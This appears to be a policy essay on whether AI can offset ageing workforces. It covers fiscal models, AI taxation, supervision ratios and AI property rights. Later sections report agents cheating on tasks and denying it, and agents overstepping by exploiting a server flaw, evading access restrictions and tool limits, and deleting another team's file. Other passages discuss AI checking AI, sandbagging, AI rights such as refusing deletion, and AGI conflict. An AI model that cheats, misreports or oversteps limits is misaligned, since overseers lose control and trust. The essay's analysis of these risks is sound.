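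The Budget Lab at Yale University models a smaller increase in growth. Productivity rises by 2.5% a year for five years, compared with 1.8% over the past decade, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook*. If everyone who loses a job finds another, debt in 2035 is 100% of GDP instead of 118%. If many people leave the workforce and the government pays each of them $5,500 a year, about what it now spends per unemployed worker, debt is 108%. If it pays about $42,000, roughly what it spends per retiree, debt is 112%.

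*AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, as saying that AI is unlikely to be "some kind of free, infinite money tree". In the article's best case, the government refuses to support displaced workers, whereas in Axios' best case hardly any displaced workers need support. Ageing makes Axios' outcome somewhat more likely because employers will have vacancies to fill, but only if displaced workers can do those jobs.

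The next table compares the three models. Their results can't be ranked directly, because they cover different periods and Harris and colleagues report deficits rather than debt.

| | Measure | Without the AI boom | Best case | With lower employment or other side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | Debt in 2056 | 175% of GDP | 81% | 126% |
| Harris and colleagues | Deficit in 2036 | 6% of GDP | 2% | Above 4% |
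| Budget Lab at Yale | Debt in 2035 | 118% of GDP | 100% | 108% to 112% |

### Britain, Germany and Japan

The UK projections are similar and cover a longer period. The Office for Budget Responsibility projects that, without a change of policy, public debt will rise from 95% of GDP in 2030–31 to 300% in 2075–76. Ageing barely changes tax revenue as a share of GDP, because both depend on the number of workers. Debt rises because non-interest spending grows from 40% of GDP to 49%.

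If productivity grows by an extra 0.4 percentage points a year, debt reaches only about 180% of GDP. AI could plausibly add that much growth, although the forecaster's central estimate is half as large and covers only the next decade. But almost all of the improvement in debt depends on the government letting spending fall below its share of GDP in the main projection.

For a wider group of countries, including Germany and Japan, the OECD expects public debt to rise from 110% of GDP to about 150% in 2036. An AI boom that also raised employment would lower the 2036 figure by 10 percentage points, according to an early estimate reported by The Financial Express. Even with the extra jobs, AI would offset only about a quarter of the increase.

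### Longer lives and rising expectations

AI could improve diagnosis and treatment, so people live longer and draw their pensions for longer. Under a US-style pension system, raising wage growth from 1% to 2% a year cuts the cost of pensions relative to wages by about 9%. If people also drew their pensions for 22 years instead of 20, the saving would shrink to about 2%.

More births would not necessarily help either. In another UK scenario, birth rates rise and death rates fall, which leaves the population 9 million larger than in the main projection by 2075. Public debt is about 40 percentage points of GDP higher, because the extra children need schools and the extra older people need pensions and health care. The Office for Budget Responsibility does not model the rise in births separately, so longer lives may account for more of the extra debt than births do. AI labour still has a clear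 fiscal advantage over population growth, because governments do not have to fund schooling or pensions for it.

AI could do more for the budget by making health care more productive. If UK health spending rose only because of ageing and higher incomes, without the extra pressure from slow productivity growth, debt would reach about 190% of GDP in 2075–76 instead of 300%. That improvement is almost as large as the one from faster growth across the whole economy, and it would not require pensions and public services to fall behind. Administration accounts for about a quarter of spending on US health programmes, and AI agents could take over a lot of that work, but nursing and personal care will be harder to automate.

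Governments may also choose to spend the gains from AI. UK public spending has mostly stayed between 35% and 45% of GDP since the Second World War, even through long periods of rapid growth. The median American's income has risen by more than 50% in half a century, after inflation, but Dynan and colleagues note that few voters support higher taxes or lower benefits. The internet boom of the 1990s helped reduce the US deficit, but the improvement was gone within a decade.

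An AI boom could increase pressure to spend. Retirees, who will make up a growing part of the electorate, would see workers or shareholders becoming much richer and would have good reason to ask for a share. A government could reasonably raise pensions in line with GDP, but it could not then count on the same growth to reduce its debt.

### Will AI destroy the labour tax base?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US technology policy think tank, argues that fears about tax revenue are overblown. ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* mainly argues that most displaced workers will find other jobs, as they did after earlier technologies. The US labour share mostly stayed between 57% and 64% from the 1950s to 2023, despite industrial machinery, computers and the internet.

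ITIF also calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before federal revenue dropped below its starting level. The answer is from 57% to 52% in the first year, and to 21% by the tenth. We can reproduce these figures with a simple formula, because the calculation uses a tax rate on labour of 17% and total revenue of about 17% of GDP, which cancel out:

labour share at which revenue is back to its starting level = 57% − (1 − 1/(1 + *g*)^*t*)

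Here *g* is yearly GDP growth and *t* is the number of years. The published figures require growth of about 4.5% a year, including inflation, so ITIF is asking when the government would collect fewer dollars, even if each dollar buys less. The table repeats the calculation with two stricter tests. The second row assumes that GDP grows by 2% a year after inflation.

| Revenue has to keep up with | Labour share needed after 1 year | After 10 years |
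|---|---|---|
| Its starting level in dollars | 53% | 21% |
| Prices | 55% | 39% |
| GDP | 57% | 57% |

The first test is far too easy for an ageing country. Pensions rise at least with prices, health spending usually rises faster than GDP, and a growing number of people need both. If revenue has to keep up with GDP, any fall in the labour share leaves a revenue shortfall.

The calculation is too pessimistic in assuming that the government collects no tax on the profits that replace wages. If the labour share fell by five percentage points and the tax rate on capital were 11 points lower than the rate on labour, the government would lose revenue worth only about 0.5% of GDP.

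The labour tax base probably won't collapse soon, as ITIF argues, but a stable tax base would not be enough to pay for ageing. In the UK projections, halving the wage share of GDP costs the government nearly 4% of GDP, while non-interest spending rises by 9% of GDP even if the wage share doesn't change.

### Taxing an economy with little paid work

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) ask what governments should tax if AI and robots can do essentially all economically valuable work. They consider two stages. In the first, people earn little from work but still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, AI systems also use a growing share of output for purposes that don't benefit people.

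In the first stage, higher taxes on wages can't make up for a falling labour share. If *s* is the labour share, the most that a tax on wages can raise is:

highest possible revenue as a share of GDP = *s*/(1 + ε*s*)

ε measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and the labour share is 60%, the limit is 46% of GDP. If the labour share is 20%, the limit is 18%, and reaching it would take a tax rate of 91%. Total US taxes, including state and local, are now about 25% of GDP.

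Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely mainly on taxing consumption. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $100 to spend buys $80 worth of goods and pays $20 in tax, whether the $100 came from wages or savings. As wages shrink, the tax still raises money from people who live off their investments.

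Taxing income from capital discourages saving. Suppose someone invests $100 at 5% a year for 30 years. Without tax, the investment grows to $432. A 30% tax on each year's return reduces that to $281, a loss of 35%, and the loss grows the longer the person waits. A consumption tax with a constant rate takes the same share whether they spend the money now or in 30 years, so it gives them no reason to spend it sooner.

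This argument applies to the *normal return* on capital, the minimum that investors need to invest. Anything above that is an economic *rent*, and taxing it does not discourage investment. Owners of land, radio spectrum or a unique dataset can earn rents, and so can an AI company with little competition. If a few companies come to dominate AI, taxes on rents could raise much more than they do now. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

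Consumption taxes also have limits. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%. People evade high taxes, or avoid them by doing more for themselves. A tax on dishwashers, for example, encourages people to wash dishes by hand, which the government can't tax. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could reduce such distortions by taxing some goods more than others. If consumption taxes still raised too little, a modest tax on the normal return to capital would be justified.

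For an ageing country, a consumption tax has the advantage that retired people pay it too. But the tax reduces what their pensions can buy, and if the government raises pensions to compensate, it gives back part of the revenue.

A shift to taxing consumption might not be very disruptive. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and that US tax breaks for saving make the income tax resemble a tax on consumption. Weinzierl is more worried about what people will do without jobs, and would use some of the revenue to subsidise work that people find meaningful.

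### Taxes on robots, compute and tokens

Several popular proposals would tax AI directly. Korinek and Lockwood judge them by whether they tax something people consume or something companies use in production. A token is a small unit of text or other data, and AI companies usually charge customers by the token. Compute means the chips and data centres that run AI.

| Tax | What the government would tax | When it makes most sense |
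|---|---|---|
| Token tax | AI output that people buy for their own use | While people consume most of what the economy produces |
| Robot services tax | Services such as home cleaning by robots | While people consume most of what the economy produces |
| Digital services tax | Subscriptions to AI services | While people consume most of what the economy produces |
| Compute tax | Ownership or use of computing hardware | Once AI systems use much of the output themselves |
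| Robot tax | Ownership or operation of robots | Once AI systems use much of the output themselves |

Governments could collect the first three through existing sales or value-added taxes, with an exemption for businesses. A tax on robots or compute would discourage companies from investing in them, a particular problem for a country that needs machines to replace missing workers. For example, a care home that can't find staff would pay more for a lifting robot, and taxpayers might have to cover the extra cost.

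Another argument for taxing robots, made by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, is that a tax could encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them. This is more persuasive where workers risk losing their jobs than where employers can't fill vacancies, and the argument no longer holds once AI can do almost everything.

Governments could also own shares in AI companies, through a sovereign wealth fund or through accounts for every citizen. The shares would pay the most if AI took over a large part of the economy, which is when taxes on wages would raise the least. Governments would not have to predict how fast AI will progress, but they would have to buy the shares before their price reflected most of the gains.

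### Taxing AI systems that accumulate wealth

Consumption taxes would raise too little in the second stage, when AI systems put most of their output into more computers, power stations and other projects of their own. This could happen because AI systems control the capital themselves, or because a few owners already consume all they want and reinvest nearly everything. Korinek and Lockwood ask how people could benefit from the wealth if AI owned property, without arguing that it should.

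They compare the problem to harvesting a growing forest. If people cut too much now, less will grow later. Suppose that capital grows by a factor of *G* each year, after the AI system has taken what it wants for its own goals. The model then works as follows:

1. The government takes a share τ, so people consume τ × *G* × this year's capital.
2. The AI system reinvests the rest, so next year's capital is (1 − τ) × *G* × this year's capital.
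3. People's wellbeing rises with the logarithm of their consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. In year *t*, wellbeing is ln τ + *t* × ln(1 − τ), plus terms that the tax doesn't affect.
4. People value wellbeing next year at β times wellbeing this year. Adding up all future years gives ln τ/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².
5. This total is highest when τ = 1 − β.

If people value next year's wellbeing at 96% of this year's, the best tax rate is 4%, whatever the AI system's goals and however fast its capital grows. The tax applies to the whole stock of capital each year, so it is much heavier than a 4% tax on profits. If capital grows by 20% a year, the tax takes about a quarter of the growth.

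The table shows what people would receive at three tax rates if capital starts at 100 and grows by 20% a year before tax.

| Yearly tax on AI capital | People's consumption in the first year | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 335 |
| 11% | 13 | 95 |
| 20% | 24 | 7 |

At 20%, the government takes more than the capital's growth, so the capital shrinks. The 11% rate is best in a version of the model where people care more about spreading consumption evenly over time. Since they expect to be much richer later, they take more now.

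Older and younger people would prefer different tax rates. It would take about 13 years for people to consume more under the 4% tax than under the 11% tax, and many pensioners would not live that long. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year who cares only about their own consumption would prefer a rate of about 9%. An older electorate might therefore vote for a higher tax and leave less for later generations.

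The result also depends on the AI system cooperating. In the model, it pays the tax in full, never hides its capital or moves it to another country, and spends the same share on its own goals whatever the tax rate. Weinzierl doubts that this assumption makes sense if people no longer control the AI, because it is unclear why such a system would let them tax it. If people remain in control, he sees little radical in the proposal, since governments already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits.

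## How much autonomy the substitution argument requires

An AI agent that needs a full-time supervisor saves almost no labour, however good its work is. How much of a shrinking workforce AI can replace therefore depends on its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person approving or checking each step. Autonomy also determines whether AI raises productivity once or can substitute for population growth year after year.

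### How many agents one person can supervise

The supervision ratio is the amount of AI labour that one person can direct and check. Suppose that *H* people each supervise *s* units of AI, and that each unit does φ of a worker's job:

AI output, in jobs = *H* × *s* × φ

If 100 people each supervise four agents (*s* = 4), and each agent does half a job (φ = 0.5), the agents do 200 jobs. If the workforce shrinks by 1% a year, 74 people are left after 30 years, and their agents do 148 jobs. Companies could start more copies, but nobody would be free to supervise them. To keep output at 200 jobs, either *s* or φ has to grow by about 1% a year. If φ stays the same, each person has to supervise 5.4 agents after 30 years instead of four.

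A single improvement in autonomy raises output once, after which output falls with the workforce again. Even so, doubling the supervision ratio offsets 69 years of 1% annual decline. Replacing population growth permanently would require the ratio to keep rising until agents worked with almost no supervision. Offsetting an ageing country's workforce decline over the next 30 years would require much less autonomy.

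The example assumes that AI can do every kind of work and that people only supervise. Suppose instead that AI can do a share *x* of all work, that each agent does a whole job, and that people move freely to whatever work is left. Output per worker, compared with an economy without AI, is then:

1 ÷ (1 − *x* + *x*/*s*)

| Share of work AI can do | 3 agents per supervisor | 10 agents | 50 agents | No supervision |
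|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 100% | 3 | 10 | 50 | No limit |

With a workforce 26% smaller after 30 years, output per worker has to reach 1.35 times its starting level to hold GDP steady. To make up the difference, AI would have to be able to do 39% of all work with three agents per supervisor, 29% with ten, and 26% with no supervision. If it can do only a quarter of the work, no amount of autonomy is enough.

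Full autonomy makes a large difference only when AI can do nearly everything. The claim that AI labour grows like a population therefore needs both full autonomy and that breadth of ability. The more modest claim, that AI can offset a few decades of ageing, needs AI that can do many kinds of work under ordinary supervision.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the US research organisation RAND, estimates how much faster an economy would grow with fully autonomous AI. It compares "Tool World", where AI only helps human researchers, with "Agent World", where AI agents are at least as productive as people, replace them in any job and can multiply.

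The Agent World model adds AI to human labour as a perfect substitute:

output = *K*^0.35 × [*T* × (*H* + φ*A*)]^0.65

*K* is physical capital, *T* is the level of technology and *A* is the number of agents. Growth then feeds on itself:

1. The economy spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper each year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price.
2. More hardware runs more agents. From some year between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents per unit of hardware also rises as computing gets cheaper.
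3. Each agent does the work of one to ten people in production, or of one to 20 people in research.
4. The extra output pays for more hardware.

In Tool World, the loop cannot start because the number of workers depends on the human population. Sytsma ran both versions 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain numbers at random.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
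|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth a year, mean of simulations | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average growth a year, median | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Size of the economy in 2045, mean (no AI = 1) | 1 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

Annual growth averages 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, which also has AI. This mean is a poor guide to the typical simulation, because a few runs grow explosively. On average, Agent World's economy is 3.55 times the size of Tool World's in 2045. At the median growth difference of 2.6 points, it would be only about 1.65 times the size.

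Several assumptions widen the gap between Tool World and Agent World. Tool World's AI makes researchers more productive but does nothing directly for accountants or nurses, so it adds 0.2 points a year, while the BIS study's median forecast for AI was equivalent to about 0.8. In Agent World, every safety problem has a solution and displaced workers cause no disruption. The results depend most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much the economy invests in computing power. Sytsma varies the first a thousandfold because nobody knows what it will be.

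The model also does not directly represent a shrinking country, since its population grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by 2045. If the workforce shrank by 1% a year, Tool World's growth would fall by roughly 1 to 1.6 percentage points, ignoring the effect on research, but its total output would still grow slightly. Autonomy would be worth more to such a country than to the one Sytsma models, but the country's economy would not collapse without it.

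Economists expect smaller gains. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a median forecast of 3.5% annual US growth if AI progresses rapidly, compared with 2.5% overall. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance of best matching the world in 2030.

Sytsma also estimates that Tool World's greater safety would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much society dislikes risk, to justify giving up Agent World's growth until 2045. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if autonomous AI could cause a catastrophe.

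### How much work agents can finish alone

The best direct evidence on unsupervised work comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which collected 240 real freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, video games and data analysis. A professional had already completed each project, taking 28.9 hours on average. The AI agents received the same instructions and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept each agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

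In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Some failures were crude, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

Such fast progress makes any argument based on the 2025 score obsolete. But the index covers only computer work, and it leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. An agent could score 100% and still be unable to do most of a nurse's or a manager's job. When an agent scores 41.3%, somebody also has to find out which projects are among the 58.7% it failed.

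### The cost of checking and of errors

When an agent tries a job first and a person takes over if it fails, the human time the job needs is:

human time per job = 1 − *p* + *c* + *e* × *d*

*p* is the share of jobs on which the agent's work is acceptable, and *e* is the share in which a serious error gets past the check. *c* is the time spent checking, and *d* is the time it takes to correct a serious error, both as fractions of the time a person would take to do the job alone.

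The Remote Labor Index gives a rough figure for *c*. Each judge took 11.4 minutes on average, so three judges took about 34 minutes, or 2% of the time the average project takes. The last three rows of the table are invented.

| | Accepted (*p*) | Checking (*c*) | Missed errors (*e* × *d*) | Human time per job | Output per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% | 2% | – | 99.5% | 1.01 |
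| Best agent, November 2026 | 41.3% | 2% | – | 60.7% | 1.65 |
| Slower checking | 41.3% | 20% | – | 78.7% | 1.27 |
| Slower checking and some missed errors | 41.3% | 20% | 10% | 88.7% | 1.13 |
| Perfect work, slower checking | 100% | 20% | – | 20% | 5 |

In the fourth row, one job in 50 contains an error that takes five times as long to fix as the job itself, which cancels about half of the remaining gain. The last row shows that if checking takes a fifth as long as doing the work, one person can never be responsible for more than five jobs, however capable the agents become.

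Most clients would probably take longer to check the agent's work than the judges did, because the judges could compare it with a finished professional version. The successes may also be in the smaller projects, since in 2025 the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of their total value. If the time a project takes is proportional to its price, checking the agent's work took more time than the agent saved.

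The work of better agents can also be harder to check. Anyone can spot a corrupted file, but it takes an engineer to find a weak joint in a convincing design. Mazeika and colleagues expect judges to agree less often as the agents' work becomes more complex. They suggest more experienced judges and longer checks, but an ageing country is losing its experienced workers to retirement.

### Agents that cheat or overstep

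Ordinary mistakes are often visible, but an agent that cheats produces work that looks finished. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

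The last column of the next table imagines one person supervising 50 agents that each do 20 tasks a day.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated | Cases a day among 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

Gray Swan designed the scenarios to reveal cheating, so the rates in everyday work are probably lower. Even so, the supervisor has less than half a minute for each task and doesn't know which eight or 41 to check. A ratio of 50 might be reasonable for the first model where mistakes do little harm, but it would be reckless for the last.

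Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Agents also overstep when they aren't being tested for honesty. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on real websites and systems. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

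In most of these cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026). Anthropic thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of them, but accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. Persistence is part of what makes an agent useful to an employer with unfilled jobs, but it also makes the agent risky to leave unsupervised.

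Most failures seem to do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports from users and rates 79% of them as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection can't show how often agents fail because it doesn't count successful tasks. If the proportions are right, a few severe errors may account for most of the damage. An employer would then do better to require approval for irreversible actions than to check everything equally.

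### Using AI to check AI

The supervision ratio could rise a long way if AI did most of the checking. Anthropic tried this after Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company searched about 481 million records of its models' activity (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 77 working years.

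The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as serious. But an earlier, narrower search, also by an AI agent, had missed a group of records that contained one of the four. The company found those records while preparing material to share with METR. So AI checking can greatly reduce the human work, but people still need an independent way to find what the checker misses, especially when the checker and the worker are similar models, which may share blind spots.

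### Driverless buses in Japan

Supporters of the substitution argument might expect governments that are short of workers to allow machines more autonomy. Driverless transport in Japan is a good test of this. The Nihon Bus Association, an industry group, has estimated that Japan will be short of 36,000 bus drivers by 2030. Since April 2023, an amendment to the Road Traffic Act has allowed vehicles to carry passengers with no driver. The government presented the change largely as a way to keep transport running in depopulated areas.

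The first service under the new law opened in May 2023 in Eiheiji, a small town in Fukui prefecture. Electric carts follow a two-kilometre route at up to 12 km/h, and one person in a control room watches three of them, replacing three drivers. At that ratio, the service could keep running at the same level while its staff shrank by 1% a year for more than a century.

The law still requires human oversight. An operator needs a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission and must appoint someone to monitor the vehicles and respond to accidents. When a cart touched an unattended bicycle in October 2023, the service stopped until the following March, although nobody was hurt. The government had set a target of about 50 driverless services by fiscal 2025, but far fewer were running by early that year. Japan changed the law because it was short of drivers, but regulators still waited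 until they thought a vehicle was safe before accepting it.

A country also doesn't need a labour shortage to allow driverless vehicles. Arizona's governor authorised cars with nobody at the wheel in 2018, when the state's population was growing quickly and officials wanted to attract technology companies. Japan's shortage seems to better explain why it started with rural buses than why it allowed driverless vehicles at all.

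### Rules that keep people in control

By contrast, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

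The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because technical standards were not ready and companies had complained about the burden, so the delay is not evidence that an ageing workforce led Europe to relax its rules.

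The United Kingdom, which is also ageing, wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Andy Burnham called for this in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office. The UK will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that covers human oversight, incident disclosure and independent checks.

Neither the Act nor the British proposal sets a general supervision ratio, and the ratio depends heavily on what "control" means. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps a day and each approval takes two minutes. A person who has to approve every step can supervise four agents in an eight-hour day, while a person who approves only one step in 50 can supervise 200. Both arrangements nominally keep a person in control, but someone responsible for 200 agents may approve whatever the agents propose.

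Legal duties also limit what employers can do with capable AI. Anthropic's research on the labour market lists legal constraints and human verification among the reasons people use AI for fewer tasks than it could theoretically help with. One example is authorising repeat prescriptions, which the researchers had not seen Claude do. A country short of pharmacists might want to change the law to let an AI agent do this, but it would first need to know how often the agent makes dangerous mistakes.

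### What a labour shortage can justify

A labour shortage explains why employers and governments want more autonomous AI. It can also help to justify that autonomy, because the alternative is then no service rather than a human worker. In a town with no bus driver, a driverless bus that is slightly worse than one with a driver may still leave residents better off than no bus. The same reasoning could support an AI agent that answers patients' questions at night in a clinic with no doctor on duty.

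But the shortage does not make the bus safer for a cyclist who never chose to use it. The shortage may also be partly due to pay and conditions. Japanese bus drivers work longer hours than the average employee for less money, and a limit on their overtime introduced in 2024 made the shortage worse. A government that could attract drivers by raising their pay has a weaker case for accepting extra risk than one that has already tried.

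The argument is weaker still when applied to AI in general rather than to one job. A shortage of drivers in Fukui is a reason to test carts on a slow, fixed route, but it doesn't support letting agents move money or run a power station without supervision. An agent also doesn't need to own property or sign contracts in its own name to fill a vacancy.

The supervision model gives a rough idea of how much keeping people in charge reduces output. If AI can do half of all work and each supervisor handles ten agents, about 9% of the workforce would be supervisors. If the agents needed no supervision, output would be 10% higher. That would be a large gain for an ageing country, but even with supervisors, output per worker would be 82% higher than without AI, more than twice the increase needed to hold GDP steady for 30 years.

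## Whether AI agents should own property and make contracts

Someone with a job does the work, may spend their employer's money, owns what they earn, and has rights as a person and a citizen. A shortage of workers is a good reason to want AI agents that can do the work, but a much weaker reason to let them spend an employer's money, own property or have those rights. Calling AI agents a "population" obscures this difference because it suggests that they could replace missing people in every respect.

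| What an AI agent might do | Example in a care home | Does a labour shortage support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do work | Keep the accounts | Yes, if the agent can do the job |
| Transact for an owner | Order supplies with the home's money | Yes, within limits the owner sets |
| Hold assets in its own name | Keep part of the fee for its work | Only if ownership makes it more productive or safer |
| Have moral or political rights | Refuse deletion, or vote | No |

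*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an AI agent called Luna sets prices, manages stock and hires staff. Luna does a manager's job without owning the shop. Making Luna the owner would not reduce the number of human assistants the shop needs.

Rights don't depend on labour. Children have rights before they start work, and retired people keep theirs. If an AI system were conscious, people might owe it protection even in a country with high unemployment. Making a million copies of it to fill vacancies would also be harder to justify. In a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. No current system is a strong candidate for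 consciousness under any leading theory.

If agents could also vote, a company could gain votes by copying them. In a country with 30 million voters, a company that ran 31 million agents could outvote everyone else.

### What is left for people

If AI agents could keep some of their output, GDP would no longer measure what is available to people, including retirees. Suppose people produce 60 and agents produce 40.

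| Arrangement | GDP | Kept by agents | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| People own everything the agents produce | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agents keep half of what they produce | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Agents keep all of it | 100 | 40 | 60 |

When agents keep half of their output, people have a third more than they would without agents, so AI ownership need not defeat the argument that agents can substitute for population growth. But people have a fifth less than if they owned all the agents' output. The usual measures of public finances would not show this difference. If GDP were 100, a public debt of 100 would be 100% of GDP but 125% of the income left for people. A 30% income tax would raise 24 instead of 30 if the agents paid nothing. Governments could tax the agents too, if they could collect the money.

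GDP includes investment, so it would stay at 100 even if the agents spent their 20 on data centres for their own projects. The other 80 would go first to workers and owners, and retirees would depend on pensions, taxes or their own shares for their part of it.

Letting agents keep part of their output could still benefit people if it made the agents productive enough. If agents keep a share *k* of their output, they have to produce 40/(1 − *k*) to provide the 40 that brings people's total to 100.

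| Share agents keep | Agents' output needed | GDP needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53 | 113 |
| 50% | 80 | 140 |
| 75% | 160 | 220 |

### The growth case for AI property rights

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that property rights would make AI that productive. They set out the case in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean systems with human-level intelligence that can pursue long-term goals, some of which people don't want. By default, AI companies would own these systems and everything they earned. Salib and Goldstein compare this arrangement to serfdom and slavery, which enriched a few owners but made societies poorer. They give four reasons to expect the same of AGI:

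1. **Effort.** A system that can't use its earnings for its own goals has no reason to work harder, and may hold back.
2. **Innovation.** It also gains nothing from a discovery that belongs to its owner. Owners may even oppose inventions that threaten their business, as American slaveholders did.
3. **Allocation.** Owners decide where their systems work. OpenAI is unlikely to let its best models do research for Anthropic, even if they would be more valuable there.
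4. **Accountability.** A system that owns nothing can't pay damages or commit itself to a contract, so the law can influence it only through people.

They would therefore give AGIs the right to own property, make enforceable contracts, and sue anyone who harms or threatens them. A share of the AGIs' earnings would still give AI companies a reason to build them.

Salib and Goldstein's best historical evidence comes from Russia. Andrei Markevich and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found that abolishing serfdom there raised industrial output by 39% to 86% and GDP by nearly 18%. Salib and Goldstein also cite East German energy workers, who were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. That comparison is weaker, because the two economies differed in much more than workers' rights.

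If ownership raised the agents' output by 18%, from 40 to about 47, people would be better off only if the agents kept less than about 15% of that output. With an 86% increase, that limit would be about 46%. Freed serfs were people, so their gains counted as a benefit to people. An AI system's gains count only if the system matters morally, or if people eventually benefit from how it spends the money.

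Salib and Goldstein expect ownership to raise the *growth rate* as well. They point out that even if agents consumed half of all resources, people would be better off once GDP was more than twice what it would otherwise have been. The table shows how long it would take to reach that point if agents took half from the start and GDP would otherwise grow by 2% a year.

| Extra growth from AI property rights | People's yearly income catches up after | Their total income since the start catches up after |
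|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 71 years | 103 years |
| 2 points a year | 36 years | 56 years |
| 5 points a year | 14 years | 25 years |

Someone who retires at 65 would probably lose from letting AI agents own property and make contracts, unless it raised growth enormously. Salib and Goldstein would deal with inequality by taxing wealthy AI systems and redistributing the money. That would help people sooner, but a heavy tax would weaken the incentives that are supposed to produce the growth.

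The argument about effort is also less convincing for AI than for people. Most people dislike work, but *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) suggests that developers might be able to train AI agents not to shirk. It also warns that developers can't be sure what goals their agents are pursuing, so training might fail. But AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP and helped to accelerate Anthropic's research without owning anything, which is strong evidence that current systems can innovate without property. Paying agents could even encourage cheating, because an agent that earned money for each accepted project would have a reason to pass the client's check whether or not its work was good.

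Allocating AI agents to the users who value them most is a real problem, but solving it doesn't require the agents to own anything. Companies already rent out their models, so a hospital that values an agent more than a call centre does can pay more for it. Competition law could deal with owners who refuse to supply their rivals.

The case for letting AI agents own property and make contracts would be stronger if future systems could deliberately underperform and nobody could detect it or train it away. Paying them might then be cheaper than trying to control them. Salib and Goldstein expect control to be expensive, partly because AGIs are harder to surveil and punish than people.

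### The safety case

Property rights might also make AI less dangerous. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that without such rights, people and partly misaligned AGIs could be caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking even though both would be better off at peace.

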